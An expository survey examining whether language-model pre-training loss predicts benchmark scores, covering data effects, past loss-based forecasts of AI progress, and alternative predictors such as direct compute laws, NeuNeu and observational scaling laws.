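Earlier research on image recognition found a similar conflict. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) ran more than 4,800 experiments and found that scores on new tasks levelled off as pre-training accuracy improved. In some cases, getting the best score on a new task required accepting worse pre-training accuracy. They measured accuracy rather than loss, so this is a parallel, not direct confirmation.

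Fine-tuning doesn't always change which model is ahead. Chen and Wei also trained Keel and an ordinary deep model on a trillion tokens and fine-tuned both on instructions. Keel's lead on GSM8K was 9.9 points before fine-tuning and 10.1 after, and its lead on MMLU went from 3.2 to 2.5.

These results cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and Han and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other kinds of post-training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful attempts, so a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. How often it succeeds at least once in several attempts may therefore matter more than its average loss. Higher weight decay increased the share of problems that the fine-tuned models solved at least once in 16 attempts, but that does not show how they would respond to reinforcement learning.

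### Different training text

Even before fine-tuning, two models with the same loss can perform differently on a task because they were trained on different text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study which choices change the curves that relate general loss to task loss. They varied the training text, architecture, tokenizer, model size, context length and optimiser settings, and only the training text changed the curves substantially.

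The table compares three models that each have 417 million parameters, use the same Llama architecture and were trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is the collection of educational web pages, and RefinedWeb is another web collection that none of the three trained on. The version of The Pile used for training leaves out copyrighted text. All figures are losses in nats per token, and the last three columns show losses on correct answers.

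| Trained on | FineWeb-Edu text | The Pile text | RefinedWeb text | Average of five validation sets | Average of five tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.74 | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.77 | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 3.82 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average validation loss, but their average task losses differ by 0.74 nats. The model trained on The Pile has the lowest average validation loss of the three but a much higher task loss than the FineWeb-Edu model. Its average validation loss is low mostly because The Pile is one of the five validation sets. On RefinedWeb, the three models' losses are within 0.08 nats of one another.

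MMLU accounts for 83% of the 0.74 figure. Without it, the difference between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models shrinks to 0.16 nats. The C4 model does better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, the test of physical common sense. So the training text changes which tasks a model is good at, and an average over tasks depends heavily on which tasks the researchers include.

Architecture had a smaller effect, but it sometimes mattered. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Llama with Mamba, which uses a running summary of the text instead of attention. When both were trained on C4 or The Pile, their average task losses differed by 0.03 nats or less. When both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, each had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that collection, but on the school science questions of ARC-Easy, Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. The gap on ARC-Easy was 0.36 for a smaller pair of models. Changing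 the architecture affected ARC-Easy loss almost as much as replacing FineWeb-Edu with C4, which raised the Llama model's loss by 0.52.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the tokenizer hardly mattered once they measured loss in bits per byte. Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens gave closely aligned curves. A few models from another developer fell off the curves, possibly because they use the same table of numbers to read and predict tokens, but the researchers did not test that explanation. They also mention a 2024 study by Nikunj Saunshi and others in which adding layers gradually during training changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy, so unusual training methods could still shift the curves.

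These differences are in task loss and may not show up in the score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models trained on different datasets followed roughly the same curve relating error rate to task loss, which suggests that these differences should eventually affect accuracy. But models this small still score near chance on some of the tests. One of the Mamba models, for example, had a lower task loss on ARC-Challenge but came no closer to beating chance.

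### Why did one study find a single curve?

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reaches the opposite conclusion, that a developer needs only validation loss to predict task performance. As evidence, it reports that the models' scores on each task fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. The models were trained on 30 million to 30 billion tokens of unique text, and some went through their text up to 64 times.

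Averaging over tasks therefore does not explain the disagreement. The single curves appeared both in accuracy on tests such as HellaSwag and in the loss on reference answers for harder tests such as GSM8K.

The range of losses could be part of the explanation, because small departures from the curve are hard to see on a plot that covers models of very different quality. The extra 1.9 points that one of the T5 models gained from depth would look like ordinary scatter on a chart where scores span 12 points. The single curve and the exceptions could then both be real, and the exceptions would matter to a developer choosing between two similar models.

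The fixed data source is probably more important. All the runs used documents from the same collection, which also supplied the validation text, and the paraphrases mainly changed the documents' style. The training data therefore never differed between runs in the way it did between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models.

The researchers also removed a likely source of exceptions when they selected training settings. They tried weight decay from 0.1 to 1.6 but chose the setting with the lowest validation loss. This would have excluded models like those Han and colleagues found better for fine-tuning, which had more weight decay and a slightly higher loss. The single curve also describes models straight after pre-training, when even Han and colleagues' OLMo-2 models ranked in the order of their losses.

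The depth results of Chen and Wei are harder to reconcile with a single curve, because their models shared the same data and had no fine-tuning. But the gaps are small, and each comes from a single pair of training runs. Repeating the runs from different random starting values would show whether depth gives a model a higher score at the same loss.

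## How have past forecasts of AI progress based on loss turned out?

Since 2020, forecasters outside the big AI companies have used loss to predict how quickly language models will improve. Their predictions of average scores across many tasks were fairly accurate for the next model or two. But they had no comparable measurements of the newer models' losses, so they mostly had to estimate them from model size and training data. These forecasts are therefore a less direct test of whether loss predicts task scores than they seem.

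### Extrapolating from GPT-3

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to predict how well larger versions of GPT-3 would perform. OpenAI had published benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes, each trained on 300 billion tokens. This was more text than was efficient for the small models, so they were unusually good for their size, and a curve of score against size would have understated the benefit of scaling up. Finnveden instead plotted scores against validation loss, assuming that models with equal loss would get similar scores.

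To compare benchmarks, Finnveden rescaled each score so that random guessing counted as 0 and the best possible result as 1. If guessing gets 25% and the best possible score is 95%, a score of 60% becomes 0.5. The best possible score was a rough estimate, usually about 5% above human performance, or a BLEU of 55 for translation. Finnveden then averaged the scores within each of 11 task categories and gave each category equal weight. OpenAI's own average had appeared to rise faster for the largest models, partly because it included ten arithmetic benchmarks that all improved late.

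Most categories improved at similar rates as loss fell. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and ANLI, a reasoning test built from questions that earlier language models had answered incorrectly. Scores on these barely rose until the loss was close to the largest model's. Finnveden thought that arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks that a model masters quickly once it has learned the method, and came to think it less likely that a little more scale would bring a sudden jump on many tasks at once.

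For the forecast, Finnveden extended straight lines and sigmoids to lower losses, then used the law from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to work out the cost of reaching them:

N = 1.35 × 10^14 / L^13.2

D = 4.24 × 10^13 / L^9.71

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each 10% cut in loss requires about 11 times as much computation. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, and more likely 100,000 to a million times. The larger amounts would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, or perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion after five to ten years of improvements in hardware and methods.

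### Checking the forecast against PaLM and GPT-4

In 2022, Finnveden added Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3. Finnveden estimated PaLM's loss from the 2020 scaling law, and PaLM's scores broadly continued the trend.

The Chinchilla paper had just shown that developers could reach a given loss with less compute by training smaller models on more text. One commenter overlaid the old and new curves and estimated a hundredfold reduction at large scale. Finnveden replied that the two losses were not comparable. The researchers had used different text and tokenizers, and the Chinchilla law has a floor of 1.69 nats per token, while the 2020 law has none. For the million-fold increase in Finnveden's forecast, the 2020 law gives a loss of about 0.9 nats, far below that floor.

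In 2023, Finnveden moved every model onto the Chinchilla scale by calculating its reducible loss:

reducible loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

This gives 0.23 nats for PaLM. For the GPT-3 models, Finnveden calculated the size and data that the 2020 law would require for their reported losses, then put those numbers into the formula. Using them instead of the true size and data changed the equivalent computation by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. Finnveden suspected that the 2020 law reflected poor training settings. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead attributes most of the conflict between the two laws to the 2020 study using small models and leaving embeddings out of the parameter count.

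The inputs for the newest models were uncertain too. The figures for PaLM-2's size and data came from a press leak, and the figure for GPT-4's training computation, 2 × 10^25 operations, was an outside estimate. PaLM-2 was close to the trend. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than predicted on ARC, worse on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and DROP (reading and arithmetic), and as predicted on HellaSwag. Its average across the four was on trend, though Finnveden had expected a higher one because training methods had improved since GPT-3.

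This is a decent result for a forecast of average scores. It is weak evidence that loss predicts scores, because the forecast used losses calculated from size, data or computation, rather than measured, for all three new models. If GPT-4's real loss was lower than estimated, the curve from loss to score was too optimistic, and the two errors cancelled out.

### A back-test on BIG-Bench and MMLU

David Owen tested this kind of forecast more systematically in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, published in 2023 by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It became a full paper in 2024. Owen collected scores for 36 model sizes from 11 families, spanning five orders of magnitude in computation.

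Owen also estimated each model's loss from its size and data, then converted that loss into "scaled compute", the computation needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of size and data. By the Chinchilla formula, for example, GPT-3's scaled compute is about a third of the computation OpenAI used, because GPT-3 was too large for its amount of data. Owen fitted a sigmoid to the weaker models' scores and used it to predict the scores of the stronger ones.

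Predictions of average scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average when made one order of magnitude ahead. Errors grew with distance, and the method required models that had already made some progress on the benchmark. Individual tasks were harder to predict: the error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. But the curves still did better than predicting each task's past average.

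Owen's curve reached 80% on BIG-Bench, roughly human level, at a scaled compute of 6 × 10^25 operations. Models have since passed that score, but it's hard to say whether they did so at the compute the curve predicted. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 86.1% on BIG-Bench Hard for a model before post-training. The model has 552 billion main parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. Counting all 552 billion in the Chinchilla formula gives a scaled compute of about 1.4 × 10^26, which fits the forecast. Counting 16 billion gives about 2 × 10^24, which would make the forecast some 30 times too high. The formula was fitted to models that use all their parameters on every token, so it doesn't show which count is right for this model.

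### Where the benchmarks stand now

Several of these benchmarks no longer separate good models from better ones. The table shows scores for three DeepSeek models before post-training.

| Model | Parameters | DROP | HellaSwag | BIG-Bench Hard | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 88.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 30.1 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 88.7 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 55.2 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 87.9 | 87.2 | 86.1 | 42.3 |

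V4-Pro is much larger than V4-Flash but scores only 0.1 points higher on DROP and 0.6 higher on BIG-Bench Hard. On SimpleQA Verified, a newer test of factual knowledge, it scores 25 points higher. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro scores 90.1% on MMLU. DeepSeek's model card lists 81.5% on WinoGrande, which leaves more room for improvement, though some of the missing points on such tests may come from ambiguous questions.

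*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where a benchmark is little help in choosing between the top systems once their scores are nearly identical. Replacements don't last long either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. A loss-based forecast needs years of scores on the same test, and few tests now stay useful that long.

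### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed the Direct Approach, a forecasting method that needs no benchmark. It estimates how much text a judge must read to tell a model's writing from a human expert's. They argue that if a judge still can't tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model must be at least as competent at producing such papers as the scientists it imitates.

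The judge compares how likely each token is to come from the human and from the model. If the human would write a certain word with probability 0.06 and the model with probability 0.03, seeing that word doubles the odds that the author is human. In logarithms, it adds 0.69 nats of evidence. Some tokens point the other way, but on human text the average gain per token equals the model's reducible loss. A judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 needs ln 10 = 2.3 nats. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives this approximation:

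tokens needed = s × ln 10 / (L − E)

L − E is the reducible loss. The slowdown factor, s, is the amount of text a human judge needs to tell the model's writing from a person's, divided by the amount needed by an ideal judge who knows all the probabilities. Halving the reducible loss doubles the length of text that can pass as human.

Liu estimates GPT-4's reducible loss at 0.14 nats. At that loss, an ideal judge would need about 16 tokens to identify GPT-4's text, and a human judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 820. The average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. For the human judge to need a whole paper, the reducible loss would have to fall to 50 × 2.3 / 5,600 = 0.021 nats. The table shows how much training computation that would take, and how the answer changes with a better judge or with the corrected Chinchilla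 constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

| Slowdown factor | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 10 | 2 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^32 |

Correcting the constants lowers the computation required for the slower judge 100-fold, while changing the slowdown factor from 50 to 10 raises it by a factor of thousands. The changes are this large because, under the scaling law, a small further drop in loss requires a huge increase in computation.

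The slowdown factor is also the least certain input. Epoch AI's default comes from a poll of its staff and has a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Liu estimated 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time. Liu's estimate assumes all the bots were as good as GPT-4, although the game used several models. The factor probably varies from person to person, since people who often use ChatGPT are much better than novices at recognising its writing.

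Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring how much slower human judges are than an ideal judge by revealing text to volunteers one word at a time until they are 90% sure whether a human or a model wrote it. Liu points out that nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so nobody can calculate how fast an ideal judge would be. Asking people to tell two language models apart would avoid this problem, because both models' probabilities are known.

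The method also extends the scaling law far beyond the models used to fit it. With the original constants, the model in the first row would need about 2 × 10^16 training tokens, over 400 times the 45 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

I find the step from imitation to competence harder to accept than the mathematics.

At a reducible loss of 0.021 nats, an ideal judge would still gather 115 nats of evidence over the whole paper. The human judge passes the model only because they miss 98% of that evidence. If the missed evidence includes mistakes in the science, the paper could look right and be worthless. The test can also fail a very competent model because it doesn't resemble a human. For example, a Go program can beat every human player and still be easy to recognise. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat their result as a soft upper bound on the computation needed.

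Epoch AI combined this bound with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when AI would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. To turn the upper bound into an estimate, it shifted the distribution towards lower values by a factor it chose by judgement. The resulting median was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 10% chance after 2084 or never. Epoch AI cautioned that this was a simple model's output, not its overall view. It is too early to score the forecast because the median date has not yet passed.

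### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders who want to repeat these forecasts with real losses need developers to publish the losses, and even a fairly open developer provides only part of what is needed. DeepSeek measured how well V4.1-Flash predicts internal documents, private code and academic material, and compared it mainly with the company's own earlier models. DeepSeek explains in its report that such tests can't be run through the interfaces that companies offer for their models. Outsiders can't repeat the test on DeepSeek's private text, but they can download the model and measure its loss on their own text. They can't do this for a closed model unless its developer provides the probabilities it assigns to that text.

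Published losses would also have to be measured in bits per byte on the same text. A public validation set would work at first, but copies of it could end up in training data and make later models look better than they are. Newly written text would avoid this problem, as long as every developer tested on it before training on it.

Pre-training loss, even measured perfectly, doesn't reflect gains from later training. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Models without this training have improved by about 6 points a year. Some of the difference may come from better pre-training, but a base model's loss is the same whether or not its developer later trains it to reason. Measuring the finished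 model's loss on web text wouldn't solve this, because post-training rewards good answers and can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Some forecasters have stopped using loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) back-tested six ways of predicting how well models carry out tasks on their own. The predictors included computation, release date, human preference ratings and a measure of general ability drawn from other benchmarks. An outsider can find or estimate all of these without access to the model's probabilities.

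## Do other measurements predict scores better than loss?

Several other measurements have predicted benchmark scores better than average loss does, but each did so for a different kind of decision. Some help a developer plan a training run, and others can only compare models that already exist. Loss is best at predicting how a larger version of the same model will score, and some of the comparisons tested it on harder predictions.

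### Predicting the score directly from computation

The simplest alternative to two-step prediction is to leave out the loss. Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. With 20 training tokens per parameter, accuracy followed

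−log Q = A/C^α

where C is the training computation and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. For most benchmarks Q is simply the accuracy. For multiple-choice tests, it is the accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0:

Q = (accuracy − guessing)/(1 − guessing)

OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 has the same form, but OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems and had to leave out the hardest ones. Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm after averaging, so they can keep problems that small models never solve.

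The hypothetical developer in the two-step example measured 37.6% accuracy at 10^20 operations and 49.9% at 10^21, on a test where guessing gets 25%. Those scores give Q = 0.168 and 0.332, and −log Q = 1.78 and 1.10, so the tenfold increase in computation multiplied −log Q by 0.62. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, −log Q will be 0.42 at 10^23 operations, which gives Q = 0.66 and an accuracy of 74.2%. The two-step forecast from the same models was 71.4%.

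Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 1.96% of the measured accuracy. Two-step forecasts had errors of 6.67% when the second curve was a straight line and 6.35% when it was a logistic curve, a type of sigmoid.

They describe these figures as averages over all their benchmarks, but 1.96% is the mean over only five multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). The direct law's average error across all twelve benchmarks, which include mathematics and programming, was 4.72%.

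The extrapolation was also short compared with the 80-fold and 200-fold forecasts for the OLMo 2 models. The choice of formula matters too, since Bhagia and colleagues' direct prediction missed by more than 30 points.

A second version of the law allows for different amounts of data per parameter:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The version that uses the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, had an average error of 6.42% on held-out runs. Neither version of the law can predict what happens when the data mixture changes. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4 web text, the law still fitted eight benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

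### Why two fits can be worse than one

Krajewski and colleagues blame the two-step method's larger errors on compounding, since the second curve can magnify any error in the predicted loss.

Lourie and colleagues calculated how much an error in one measurement shifts the forecast in the first step. If the irreducible loss is known, the scaling law is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values. The weights depend on how far each model is from the centre of the fitted range and how far the forecast extends. Suppose the law is fitted to five models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before. A 1% error in the largest model's reducible loss shifts the forecast by 1% for a model with 100 times its computation, and by 1.4% for one with 10,000 times. The same error in the middle model shifts either forecast by only 0.2%.

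*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a case where the first step, forecasting bits per byte, caused the failure. The curve from bits per byte to accuracy fitted well, but when the researchers held out enough of the larger models, the forecast of bits per byte was inaccurate, which made the predicted scores inaccurate too.

Some of the two-step curves' error in the Apple results may come from using the wrong shape of curve, rather than from compounding. These curves fitted the smaller models less closely on average, explaining 94% and 97% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 99% for the direct law.

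Predicting a loss first and then converting it to accuracy still helps when the small models can't beat guessing. Krajewski and colleagues fit only runs that score at least 5 percentage points above guessing, so they have nothing to fit on a benchmark where no small model reaches that threshold. The loss on the correct answers often keeps falling even when accuracy is near chance. The developer still needs results from some stronger models to learn how that loss converts to accuracy. Meta used Llama 2 results for this in its Llama 3 forecast.

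### A law for the whole training run

A forecast of the final score doesn't tell a developer whether a run is on course halfway through. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, extended scaling laws to the entire run. They found that models of different sizes have nearly the same loss curve after rescaling. This requires a fixed number of training tokens per parameter and a fixed pattern for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. Their formula is

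M(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) × M₀ + Φ(x) × M_final

M(x) is the loss, or another measurement, after a fraction x of the run. M_final is its final value as predicted by an ordinary scaling law, M₀ is a fitted constant, and Φ describes the shared shape of the curves and equals 1 at the end of the run. If the predicted final loss is 2.0, M₀ is 1.5 and Φ is 1.2 at the halfway point, the loss there should be −0.2 × 1.5 + 1.2 × 2.0 = 2.1.

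For benchmarks, Bu and colleagues first transform the accuracy into

ln[(accuracy − a)/(1 − accuracy)]

where a is the accuracy of guessing. They then fit a power law in computation to this quantity. The curves for HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and several other benchmarks also had a common shape.

Bu and colleagues' numerical forecasts, however, are all of loss. For example, they forecast the loss of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, using the first 3 of its 95 checkpoints, much smaller models, and Microsoft's own scaling law for the final loss. Their average error over the remaining checkpoints was 0.34%. They did not test whether their accuracy curves forecast benchmark scores better than a conversion from loss would.

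### Learning from early scores and single tokens

A training run's early scores help predict its later ones. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Michael Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast those later scores. Its inputs are the benchmark scores so far, the amount of training between them, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of web text. It outputs a range of likely future scores. They trained it on 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks.

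Hu and colleagues then gave NeuNeu the first 20% of each new run and had it predict scores for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves that convert average loss into accuracy, one for each task, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

They also trained versions of the network with less information. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

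| Task | Logistic curve from average loss | Network with early scores only | Early scores and average probability | Early scores and single-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Across all the tests, about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve came from using early scores and a more flexible predictor. The other 10%, roughly 0.16 points, came from the single-token probabilities. Averaging the loss therefore discards useful information, but usually little that a forecaster with early scores would need. On HellaSwag, however, the single-token probabilities cut the error almost in half.

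Adding the average probability did not help overall, and on some tasks it made the forecasts worse. This is weaker evidence against average loss than it looks, because that version of the network blends the averages from all earlier checkpoints into a single value, so its forecasts can't use how the average changed during the run.

NeuNeu also worked better on unfamiliar models than the logistic curve, whose errors were about four times as large on Pythia and on OLMo-Hybrid, which is not a pure Transformer, as on new runs of familiar models. In Hu and colleagues' comparisons of two runs, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, and the logistic curve 63.7%. NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were also reasonable, with 77.6% of the true scores falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

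The drawback is that a developer has to complete the first fifth of the run before getting a forecast. Hu and colleagues also tested the method only on classification tasks, so they don't know how well it would work when a model has to write an answer.

### Following a worked solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the steps of a good solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this idea to rank models without running the benchmark. They gave each model problems with worked solutions and recorded its predictions for each token of the solutions. The model generates no text, so a measurement takes under five minutes.

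From these predictions they calculate 80 statistics, each a weighted average:

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here m is a measurement at one token, such as whether the solution's token was among the model's top five choices, and w is the weight of that token. There are ten measurements and eight kinds of weight. Suppose a solution has four tokens and the model's top choice is right for all but the first token. The model's unweighted accuracy is 75%. If the weights are the model's uncertainty at each token, say 0.50, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.35, its score drops to 50%, because it was wrong where it was least certain.

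Patel and colleagues call these expert solutions, but three large open models wrote the ones used in the ranking test, and some of those have wrong final answers. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They used four of the benchmarks and a random 60% of the models to learn how to combine the statistics, then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

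| Predictor | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on the solutions, weighted by the solution writer's probabilities | 0.33 |
| One chosen statistic | 0.54 |
| Three chosen statistics | 0.78 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

This is about the hardest possible test for loss because the models differ in training text, post-training and tokenizer. Two models with the same loss can therefore have different scores. The correlation of 0.36 here doesn't mean that loss would rank several sizes of one model poorly.

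Measuring loss on more relevant text did not by itself predict the ranking well. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ordinary loss on the worked solutions had a correlation of 0.27 with the right ranking, compared with 0.52 for loss on web text. The combined statistics reached 0.91 in one test. The improvement must therefore come largely from the choice of statistics and how the method combines them.

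The combination had an advantage over loss, though, because it was fitted using benchmark scores. A developer with scores on four benchmarks could rank the models by their average score. The main comparison doesn't include that baseline, so it is unclear how much the statistics add beyond it.

### Choosing data and extending a run

Patel and colleagues used the same statistics to choose between training datasets. They computed these statistics for very small models trained on each of 25 datasets from DataDecide, then predicted which datasets would produce better models with 1 billion parameters. The best statistic ordered more than 85% of the 300 pairs of datasets correctly, using models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's computation. Matching that accuracy with benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much computation, because the very small models score close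 to chance on benchmarks. The 85% is probably a little optimistic, since Patel and colleagues picked the best statistic after seeing the results.

They also predicted the final scores of OLMo-3-7B from checkpoints in the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. The average error over ten benchmarks was about 2.4 points when they predicted from their statistics, 5.9 from loss and 5.5 from computation. But the statistics were the best predictor on only half of the benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, the error was 4.9 points with the statistics and 0.1 with loss. All these results come from a single training run.

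The statistics may be most valuable after pre-training, when loss on web text no longer tracks a model's progress. On post-training checkpoints of the same model, the chosen statistics followed smooth curves that Patel and colleagues could extend to nearly twice as many steps. Patel (2026) argues in a summary of the work, *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, that a few worked solutions will always be easier to obtain than a full test environment. That seems plausible for mathematics or science, but the method is untested on tasks where a model has to act over many steps.

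### Predicting one benchmark from others

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so known scores can predict a missing one. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this pattern to forecast scores without losses or new training runs.

They collected scores on eight common benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for the few weighted sums of the scores that best summarise the differences between models. Three such sums explained about 97% of the variation, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. The predicted score on a new task is

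score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three summary values, σ is a sigmoid, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, this is the logistic curve David Owen used for benchmarks, with a few measured abilities in place of scale.

Within a model family, the first summary value rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they gain from the same compute, so a single curve based on compute works poorly across families.

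Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models and used it to predict stronger models' scores on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. The table shows the typical errors of these predictions, converted from mean squared errors to points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Predicted from training computation | Predicted from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
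| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024. They later checked them on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and report that the predictions held up. The method also works for closed models whose size and training data are secret. They predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents from the results of weaker models, with typical errors of about 1.5 and 6 points on the strongest held-out models.

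Ruan and colleagues compared their method only with computation and model size, so their results don't show that other benchmarks predict scores better than loss does. They also note that the method doesn't transfer directly to planning pre-training, and that test questions in the training data could distort the results.

The method needs nearly complete scores, which public tables rarely provide. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested it on a table with 76.7% of the entries missing, after filling the gaps with estimates. The method did worse than BenchPress, which uses every score available for a model.

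Benchmark summaries can also replace model size in other scaling laws. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) used them to study language models adapted to handle images. A single formula, with the same constants for every model family, fitted the image-task accuracy of 32 models with an average error of 1.3 points.

### Which method suits which decision?

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how accurate they are.

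| Decision | Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a larger run | Direct prediction | Smaller models with the same data mixture that already beat guessing | Short extrapolations so far |
| Planning a larger run | Two-step prediction | Smaller models and a reliable curve from loss to score | Small errors in loss can become large errors in score |
| Deciding whether to continue a run | NeuNeu | Early scores, token probabilities and many past runs to learn from | No forecast before the run starts |
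| Choosing training data | Statistics on worked solutions | A very small model for each dataset, and worked solutions | No single statistic is best everywhere |
| Ranking finished models | Statistics on worked solutions | Token probabilities, worked solutions and scores on related benchmarks | Unclear advantage over using those scores alone |
| Ranking finished models | Observational scaling laws | Many models' scores on the same benchmarks | Little help in planning pre-training |

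It makes sense to try both direct and two-step prediction when planning a run, since the same small models can supply the data for both. The choice hardly matters if the forecasts differ by only a few points, as in the invented example. If they differ by much more, training one more intermediate model would help show which curve is wrong.

For a closed model, observational scaling laws are usually the practical choice because they need only published scores. NeuNeu and the statistics on worked solutions require token probabilities, which the model's developer may not provide.

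## Can training loss predict how well a model forecasts world events?

A language model can forecast events by giving each possible outcome a probability. Its training loss ought to indicate how good those probabilities are, because loss measures how well the model predicts words. But no study seems to have plotted the accuracy of event forecasts against measured pre-training loss. The nearest evidence relates forecasting to training computation, model size or scores on other benchmarks, and the results depend on the kind of forecast and how researchers score it.

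### Loss is a forecasting score for words

If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 nats.

A model's loss on a token is the logarithmic score of a forecast whose possible outcomes are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

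Both scores are proper, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines as giving the best expected score to a perfect forecast. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability of the event is q, the expected score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

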